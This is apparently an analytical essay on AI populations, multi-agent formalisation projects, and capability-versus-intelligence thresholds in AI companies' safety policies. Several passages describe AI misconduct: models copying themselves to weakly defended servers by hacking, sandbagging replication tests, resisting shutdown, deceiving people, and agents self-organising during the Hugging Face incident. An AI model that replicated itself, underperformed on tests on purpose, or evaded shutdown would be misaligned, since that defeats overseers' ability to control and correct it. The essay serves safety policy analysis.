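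### Kasparov against the World

A chess game in 1999 was a rough test of whether many weaker players could match a stronger one. Garry Kasparov, widely considered the best player alive, played White online against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose their moves by vote. He won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

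Voting alone would probably not have troubled Kasparov, since Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an Internet crowd three years earlier. But Kasparov's opponents also had official analysts, a discussion board and more than a day to choose each move. One of the analysts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, found a tenth move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and it opened up the position. She then kept a tree of the moves people had suggested and the replies that refuted them, which spared the team duplicated work and gave voters a reason to agree. They followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, and the game was still a theoretical draw at that point, as computers later proved. They made the losing move on the 54th, when they followed her again although another analyst had a better idea.

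It is hard to say how much the team's size helped, because the team also had help from grandmasters, other strong players and chess programs, and Kasparov had advisers of his own. Fifty thousand copies of an average club player would have included no one as strong as Krush, and they might all have voted for the same blunder. The game suggests that a well-organised group can come close to matching a better individual, but only if some of its members are very good.

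### Why a million workers are not a million times faster

Suppose that a project would take one graduate 100 weeks of continuous work. Any number of people can share 95 of those weeks, but the other five consist of steps that must follow one another. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the resulting limit. If p is the share of the work that people can divide and n is the number of workers, the project goes faster by a factor of

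S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With p at 0.95 and n at a million, S is just under 20. The graduates finish the shared part in about a minute and then need five weeks for the rest. A thousand graduates would finish only 16 hours later than a million. The single graduate who thinks a thousand times faster would complete the whole project in about 17 hours, because speed shortens the sequential steps as well. But thinking faster would not shorten the five weeks if they were spent waiting for cells to grow.

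Amdahl's law leaves out the time spent on coordination. A million graduates form about 500 billion pairs, and if each graduate spent one second on a message from every other, the reading alone would take each of them eleven and a half days. Large groups therefore rely on managers, documents and fixed procedures, which make them slow to change their minds. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the retailer Target. An employee can stop a shoplifter as quickly as anyone else could, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures that put the employee there.

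Adding scientists may also bring diminishing returns. One reader of the guide had counted significant advances and claimed that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot keep track of most of what their colleagues publish. Another reader, who worked on graphene, replied that earlier researchers had made the easy discoveries. The first graphene paper reported fairly simple work and led to a Nobel Prize, and each of his experiments since had been harder than the last.

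On either explanation, a million times as many researchers would make far fewer than a million times as many discoveries. The second would limit a population of AIs more than the first, because copies might organise themselves better than human scientists do, but better organisation would not make the remaining problems easier.

### What teams of AI agents did in 2026

Some of the best evidence on AI teamwork comes from formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise parts of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. In their tests, letting agents construct proofs in parallel cut the time by 76 per cent, a 4.2-fold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, the work that the agents could not divide was at most 24 per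 cent of the total.

Dependencies within the proofs also limit how much adding agents could speed up the work. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese news report on the project, the finished network contains 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of statements that each depend on the previous one has 458 links. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depends on, even unlimited agents could work only about 66 times as fast as one.

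Agents can partly escape this limit, because one agent can use a theorem before another has proved it, as long as they agree on exactly what it states. Anthropic organised its formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem this way. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of the theorem in 1995, and people expected the formalisation to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents running its model Claude did it in 11 days in August 2026, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

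The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that two members of DAPLab, a Columbia University group, built with two colleagues (DAPLab, 2026). The platform keeps a shared map of theorems and the links between them, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. Krush's tree had done much the same for the chess team. Anthropic credits the success to this better organisation rather than to cleverer agents.

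Anthropic's day-by-day account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, describes agents correcting one another. On the third day, one agent found an error in another's planned argument, and the second agent dropped the plan. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. People occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

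The agents were fast as well as numerous. Together they produced about six billion tokens, which would take one person 25,000 working days, or about a century, at the pace of human thought that Denain and colleagues assume. If there were 50 agents, each produced around 126 tokens a second, some fifteen times that pace. They also knew far more number theory than a typical graduate. Because the project combined many agents, high speed and specialised ability, it can't separate their effects.

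People did more in the year's other large project. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which formalised the whole classification of finite simple groups in 24 days and 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 human contributors and show the initial blueprint the agents received. Axiom also consulted experts in the field. The work uncovered 34 notable problems in the published record and produced a new result in group theory.

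About 100 mathematicians together wrote the roughly 15,000 pages of the original classification over several decades, which no individual could have done. But they also overlooked things that a single careful author might have caught. Nie and colleagues recount that one part of the proof was still missing more than two decades after mathematicians announced that the classification was complete.

Both AI teams worked far faster than human teams could have, but they started from proofs that people had already found. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. AI can also do original mathematics, as its work on the Riemann hypothesis showed. But formalisation suits large groups of agents unusually well, because the computer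 rejects every faulty step and agents can combine their work without trusting one another. A team that plans a hospital or negotiates a treaty can't check its work this way. These projects are good evidence of superhuman teamwork in one field, but Bostrom's definition requires it in many.

### Whether human level would be a brief stage

A population that is not yet a superintelligence might soon build one. Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but each could eventually create the others. The same reasoning applies to a million competent graduates, who could staff every leading AI laboratory many times over and could design systems more capable than themselves.

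*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper published by Forethought, estimates that falling running costs and growing computing power together allow such a workforce to grow to about 25 times as many equally able AIs each year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If AI research effort had just matched human research effort, the two combined would be about thirteen times as large a year later.

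The paper treats this as a low estimate, because developers can use the same gains to run fewer but smarter systems. In some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, so smarter systems would often be worth more than extra copies. Companies already tend to use models close to the best available. AI would stay at human level while its numbers exploded only if owners kept choosing more copies over better systems, or couldn't make better ones. Owners are unlikely to keep choosing copies, so the length of the human-level stage depends mostly on how hard the next improvements are.

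AI agents can already do some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23 per cent of the performance that weak supervision loses. A team of agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

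Choosing what to work on is harder for the agents. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models propose a next step. A separate model, which was shown how the work had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

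Amdahl's law also applies to a laboratory. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became the new bottleneck. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It still expects progress to compound if people choose the directions and AI does everything else.

Two assessments in late 2026 reached different conclusions about the overall effect. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building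 Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

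The two assessments could both be right, since they concern different companies and measure progress in different ways. Even if METR's figure is right, the human-level stage would still occur but would be shorter. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would have taken four years at the old pace, it would take two at twice the pace, or less if progress kept accelerating.

Two years would be enough for a population explosion. At 25-fold growth a year, the 7 million digital workers that Denain and colleagues estimate for one company would become 175 million in the first year. Two years would probably not be enough for an industrial explosion, because Binder expects physical output to take several years to double for the first time. By the time that growth became fast, AI systems well above human level might be directing most of it. A short human-level stage therefore weakens the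 case for an industrial explosion without superintelligence much more than the case for a population explosion.

### Whether counting copies misses the point

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that when AI becomes dangerous depends on its ability, and that the number of copies matters little. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the book's website, they argue that the hard part is getting computers to solve a problem at all, and that speed and volume follow soon afterwards. They expect that soon after AIs become clever enough for a million of them to take over, a million will be running.

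They also doubt that one running copy of an AI is comparable to one person. They estimate that around 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running in August 2025, but give the figure little weight. Denain and colleagues' central estimate for the same model was 7 million workers, 35 times as many, because they compared the model's output with a person's instead of counting running copies. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem are also hard to compare with people. Each knew more mathematics than almost any graduate, yet the best models of November 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an office employee.

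Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a headcount is a poor measure of what such systems can do. They go too far when they write that population growth which takes humans hundreds of years "can occur in minutes with AI". Growth that fast is possible only on existing computers that somebody is willing to switch over to running AIs, and further growth has to wait for new chips.

How much the number of AI copies matters also depends on the kind of harm. Breaking into a hundred thousand badly defended computers is mostly a large amount of ordinary work, so the number of copies is a good guide to how much of it they could do. But one much more capable AI might do more to outwit a capable government than another million copies of a graduate-level AI.

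## Whether to set danger thresholds by capability or by intelligence

Companies and governments that want to act before AI systems become dangerous have to decide what should trigger precautions. They can tie safeguards to particular abilities, such as hacking or autonomous replication, or they can track a system's general intelligence and add safeguards as it rises.

Both approaches are in use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of specific abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of training computation as a proxy for general ability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

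The difference matters for a small model such as Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself from Canada to India in the tests by Air and colleagues. If Alibaba trained this model on 36 trillion tokens, the figure that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives for the company's larger Qwen3-max, the rule of six operations per token for each weight puts the total at

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

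operations, a little over half the European limit. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, but somebody would first have to find out what the model can do, and that takes a test of the particular ability.

### Crucial capabilities

The usual argument about superintelligence is that an AI system could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. Sotala (2018), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, points out that a takeover needs only some of a superintelligence's abilities. A system with those abilities would be just as dangerous, however poor it was at everything else. Sotala calls them crucial capabilities and thinks they could emerge at any point between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and superintelligence.

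His summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, gives three examples: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Bostrom was mainly concerned with an AI system powerful enough to dominate the world completely. Sotala adds a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. In one of his scenarios, several developers build weak systems with goals of their own. Each system predicts that a stronger rival will appear soon, so it acts early despite poor odds, and some of the failed attempts are themselves catastrophic.

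Sotala notes that human-level intelligence is already enough to cause enormous damage, since whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. But that person is dangerous because of their position rather than any unusual skill. Two equally able AI systems could likewise pose very different risks if only one had access to something important, and testing their abilities would not reveal the difference.

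Replication is an odd item on such a list because copying does little harm by itself. The Morris worm could only spread, and it clogged computers for two days. Copying matters mainly because it multiplies the effects of whatever else a system can do. A threshold for replication therefore makes most sense in combination with thresholds for other capabilities. For example, a system that can both copy itself and commit fraud deserves more concern than a system that can do only one of these.

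### The case for naming abilities

Separate thresholds for individual capabilities make sense only if a narrow set of skills can cause harm. In the copying experiments, models far below human level spread between weakly defended computers, which supports a separate threshold for that ability. The experiments don't support one for an industrial explosion, which would require skills covering most of the physical economy.

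AI abilities are also uneven, so an average can hide the one that matters. The first version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from July 2025, gives scores for 18 models on eleven tests. Two of the models have almost the same average:

| Test | QwQ-32b | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 70 | 30 |
| Assistant's tasks that require tools (GAIA) | 8.5 | 56.4 |
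| Average of all eleven tests | 65 | 63 |

Installing a model on an unfamiliar server resembles an assistant's task much more than a mathematics problem. A regulator who used the average would treat the two models alike, even though one was more than six times as good at the kind of work copying requires.

A named skill is also easier to test than intelligence. To test self-replication, an evaluator can check whether a working copy of the model responds from the new machine, and usually learns the result within hours. Biological risk is harder to test. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such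 studies ended. Replication tests avoid that delay, but a model might do badly on them on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and studies as a risk in its own right.

The last argument concerns timing. A small gain in ability can lift the reproduction number past 1, and nothing need happen on a general scale of intelligence to mark the moment. Even a company that tests regularly could miss it. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full round of tests when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one tested (a measure that combines computing power with better methods), or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. At that pace a fourfold gain takes

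ln 4 / ln 35 ≈ 0.39 years

or nearly five months. In Air and colleagues' tests, the success rate rose from 16 to 81 per cent between two Claude models released three months apart. Three months at the average pace brings only a 2.4-fold gain, so the rule about compute would not have required a full test of a successor that arrived so soon.

The obvious remedy is a margin of safety: acting while a model is still well short of the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company dropped the fixed figure a year later because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. That assessment is fair, but uncertainty about a margin is usually a reason to make it larger.

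### How closely abilities move together

Thresholds for separate abilities would be largely redundant if all abilities rose together, and to a considerable extent they do. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared dozens of language models on standard tests and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and three factors for about 97 per cent. One reason is that larger training runs improve many abilities at once, as Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They add that a system which writes better code might also write the code to replicate itself.

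Test scores are less strongly correlated for the abilities that matter most here. In the 2025 scores from the Shanghai laboratory, two tests of academic knowledge (GPQA and MMLU-Pro) have a correlation of 0.95, while competition mathematics and the assistant's tasks have a correlation of only 0.55. These scores count a model with and without extended reasoning as two entries. Epoch AI found a similar split in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The next factor after general ability separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite strengths.

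Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between models' general ability and their success at replication, so general ability accounted for roughly half of the variation between models (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Knowing a model's general score would shrink the typical error in predicting its replication success by only about 28 per cent, since √(1 − 0.48) is 0.72. The models tested ranged from under 2 billion parameters to 123 billion. A correlation across such a wide range makes the score look more useful than it would be for predicting which of two similarly strong leading models is better at replication.

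So general ability is a good guide to when a dangerous skill is likely to appear across the industry, but it doesn't reliably show whether a given model has that skill. This suggests using general progress to decide when to test models, then testing them for specific abilities, as Anthropic's fourfold rule did.

Any score, general or specific, also depends on whether it records a model's best performance or its reliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can perform and hide how badly it can perform.

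The ceiling matters for breaking into computers, because a copy that fails ninety-nine times can try again, while the floor matters for staying hidden, because one blunder may expose the copy. Suppose that 97 and 86 per cent were a copy's chances of avoiding such a blunder each day (the exam did not measure this). The copy would last 33 days on average in the first case and 7 in the second. If it produced one new copy every ten days, its reproduction number would be 3.3 or 0.7. A test that counts any success in ten attempts as a pass would not reveal this difference.

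### The case against relying on a list

Copying a model to a weak server is a narrow skill, but the model needs much broader abilities to survive there while people try to remove it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, obtain resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. A system that could do all of this would have to earn money, deceive people and recover from setbacks, so it would probably be close to human level overall.

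Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for both copying and surviving and growing. The experiments measured copying, which requires only a few skills. Company policies are mainly about surviving and growing, which require so many skills that the list starts to resemble general intelligence. Evidence about hacking supports both views. The February 2026 version of the Shanghai report found a strong correlation between general reasoning and success in hacking exercises. But the same models consistently failed tasks that needed long planning, and they rarely corrected a first attempt that went wrong. The ability to carry out long plans and recover from mistakes might develop later than general reasoning, and a population of AIs under attack would need it.

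The dangerous level of ability also changes with circumstances. In Sotala's example of biological weapons, the skill an attacker needs depends on how good the world's defences are. Similarly, if owners connected twice as many suitable, unprotected machines, a model copying itself would need only half the success rate to keep growing in number. Cheaper memory could also lower the required rate without any change to the model. A company can retest and withdraw a model if it has kept the weights private, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so the threshold for releasing one should allow for conditions several years ahead.

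The Shanghai framework deals with part of this problem by defining risks by a combination of the environment where people use a system, the source of the threat and the ability that enables it. This is more realistic than a score alone, but evaluators have to estimate facts about the world as well as about the model.

A list of capabilities can also leave out one that turns out to matter. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents organised themselves through a message board, which was one of the most important things they did. The cybersecurity category covered the attack itself, but none of the three categories covered this self-organisation. The closest entry among OpenAI's research topics was collusion with AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

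Another gap is persuasion, which is one of Sotala's three examples. The Shanghai laboratory placed most of the models it tested in 2025 in its warning zone for persuasion and manipulation. But when OpenAI revised its framework that year, it said it would handle persuasion separately, through rules on how its models behave and how customers use them. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2024 thresholds because it thought the ability was too poorly understood.

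Defining a danger by its result avoids such omissions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whatever skills caused it. But nobody can test for loss of control directly before it happens, so evaluators still need a list of abilities to look for.

Thresholds based on intelligence have similar problems. A general score would require the same precautions for an AI that is brilliant at mathematics but cannot use a computer as for one that is an average hacker. It also doesn't show which precautions a high-scoring AI needs. Filtering questions about viruses and securing the model's weights, for example, protect against different dangers. And someone still has to choose the score at which precautions begin.

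### Autonomous replication in company policies

Autonomous replication was one of the first abilities that AI companies tested for. In early 2023 ARC Evals, the organisation now called METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release and found it ineffective at replicating on its own. Later that year the group published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which tested four simple agents on twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password on a computer to a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The group warned that these results could not rule out the ability in the next generation of models. It said it singled out replication because limiting what a system can do becomes much harder once the system can obtain resources and copy itself.

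Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made early signs of this ability a trigger for its third safety level, ASL-3, which included stronger protection against theft of the weights. A model would show such signs if it succeeded at half of a fixed set of tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint", which a model would reach by doing a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then run more tests and prepare safeguards faster, but the safeguards would not automatically take effect.

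Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed replication skills at that level required ASL-3. The checkpoint was also much broader than the measure it replaced, covering software work in general as a step towards both replication and automated AI research. The company had moved some way from testing for a specific ability towards tracking general competence.

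In a LessWrong discussion titled *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic complained that Anthropic had "downgraded" the threshold without explaining its reasoning or committing itself to any particular action. Anthropic had said that it aimed to have the stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. But the critic was right that Anthropic stated its new belief without giving the evidence that had changed its mind. Outsiders could not tell whether it had learned that the risk was smaller or only that its models were nearing the old threshold.

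Events since then partly support the company. Many models have acquired basic skills for copying themselves, but nobody has reported a self-sustaining population. The misuse protections in the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 mainly targeted chemical and biological risks.

A complete rewrite followed in February 2026. Air and colleagues note that replication then disappeared from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic's reasons concerned thresholds in general. It had found preset levels of ability far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. None of these reasons implies that replication is harmless. The ambiguity argument also applies less to replication than to the thresholds Anthropic kept, because copying can be tested less ambiguously than biological knowledge.

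The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mixes several approaches. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. Another depends partly on a system's position. It covers systems that have some capacity for independent action and deceit, that people rely on heavily, and that have wide access to sensitive assets. This threshold can distinguish between two equally able systems in different places, but it fits a trusted system inside a laboratory much better than a population of copies on neglected servers.

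The threshold for automated research comes closest to tracking intelligence. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in pace, or the company expects it to, and AI's own contribution is probably one of the reasons. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9²) in a year.

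Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 and admitted that it had been hard to apply. One question was whether the threshold would be met if AI greatly sped up research while other causes slowed it down by as much. Anthropic decided that it would not. In November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. General measures therefore seem at least as open to interpretation as named abilities.

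Critics objected more to the loss of firm commitments than to the choice of measure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle was flexibility. Their complaint applies whether thresholds are set by capability or by intelligence, since neither kind does much good if a company can move the threshold when a model approaches it.

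### OpenAI's research category

In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI treated replication as part of a tracked category called model autonomy. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or lower in every tracked category once safeguards were in place. In April 2025 it divided model autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became a tracked category. Replication and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, became research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not use on their own to decide whether to release a model.

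OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators must be able to measure abilities that correlate closely with that harm. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI moved replication because its account of how the ability would lead to harm was not yet mature enough.

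The condition about measurement partly supports this reason, since no experiment has measured whether a population of copies would grow. But the account may never mature if nobody collects the missing facts. OpenAI or a government could collect some of them without releasing anything, for example by surveying how many computers on the Internet are insecure and powerful enough to run a small model.

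OpenAI's definition counts replication only when a model manages it without using abilities that the company tracks elsewhere, such as cybersecurity. A model that spreads by hacking, as the models in Air and colleagues' tests did, therefore falls under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it limits the replication category to models that spread by legal or merely deceptive means, such as renting servers with money they have earned.

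Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the revision. Some praised its clearer categories and stronger emphasis on threats such as replication, while Air and colleagues point out that replication no longer stands in the way of a release. Both descriptions are accurate, since OpenAI gave replication its own heading but removed its immediate consequences. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on a discussion forum, called the new structure more sensible but expressed moderate concern about the thresholds. It also concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment, because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

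### Red lines

Scientists' statements have been stricter about replication than company policies are. Pan and colleagues trace the concern to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Under one of the principles, systems that improve or replicate themselves in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity" should be strictly controlled. Growth in numbers is thus a separate danger from growth in intelligence. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

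Read literally, that proposal forbids an ability rather than an act, and many freely available models now have that ability. Pan and colleagues read it literally when they announced in December 2024 that AI systems had passed the red line. The Shanghai laboratory sorts models into three zones: green for routine use, yellow for stronger safeguards and controlled use, and red for suspending development or deployment. Seven months after that announcement, it reached a different conclusion on replication, placing most models in green, several reasoning models in yellow, and none in red.

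The two groups set different thresholds, but they did not contradict each other about what models can do. Pan and colleagues counted any working copy as crossing the line, while the Shanghai laboratory reserves red for outcomes it considers unacceptable. Even groups that agree on which ability to watch must still decide how much of it is too much. A line at the first successful copy comes so early that nobody stops for it, but waiting until a population cannot be contained may be too late. The Shanghai laboratory's yellow zone sensibly attaches a smaller response to an earlier sign. The laboratory's 2026 update kept replication on the list and added a test in which a system faces repeated threats of termination.

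### A threshold that took effect

In August 2026, evidence about a specific ability affected the pace of AI development. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under its framework, the company had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and the Hugging Face incident as the two signs of growing risk that prompted its new measures. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began to rewrite the framework and introduced monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI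 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new security holes in a wide range of strongly defended systems and turn them into working attacks. The episode is evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does, although the pause came just after a public incident that would have put pressure on OpenAI anyway.

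Replication needs its own threshold, even if there is a high one for hacking, because copies do not have to enter well-protected systems if there are enough badly protected ones. A small model could spread between television boxes while far below Astra's level. The two companies' policies also do not cover the models most likely to do this, which are small open-weight models from other developers.
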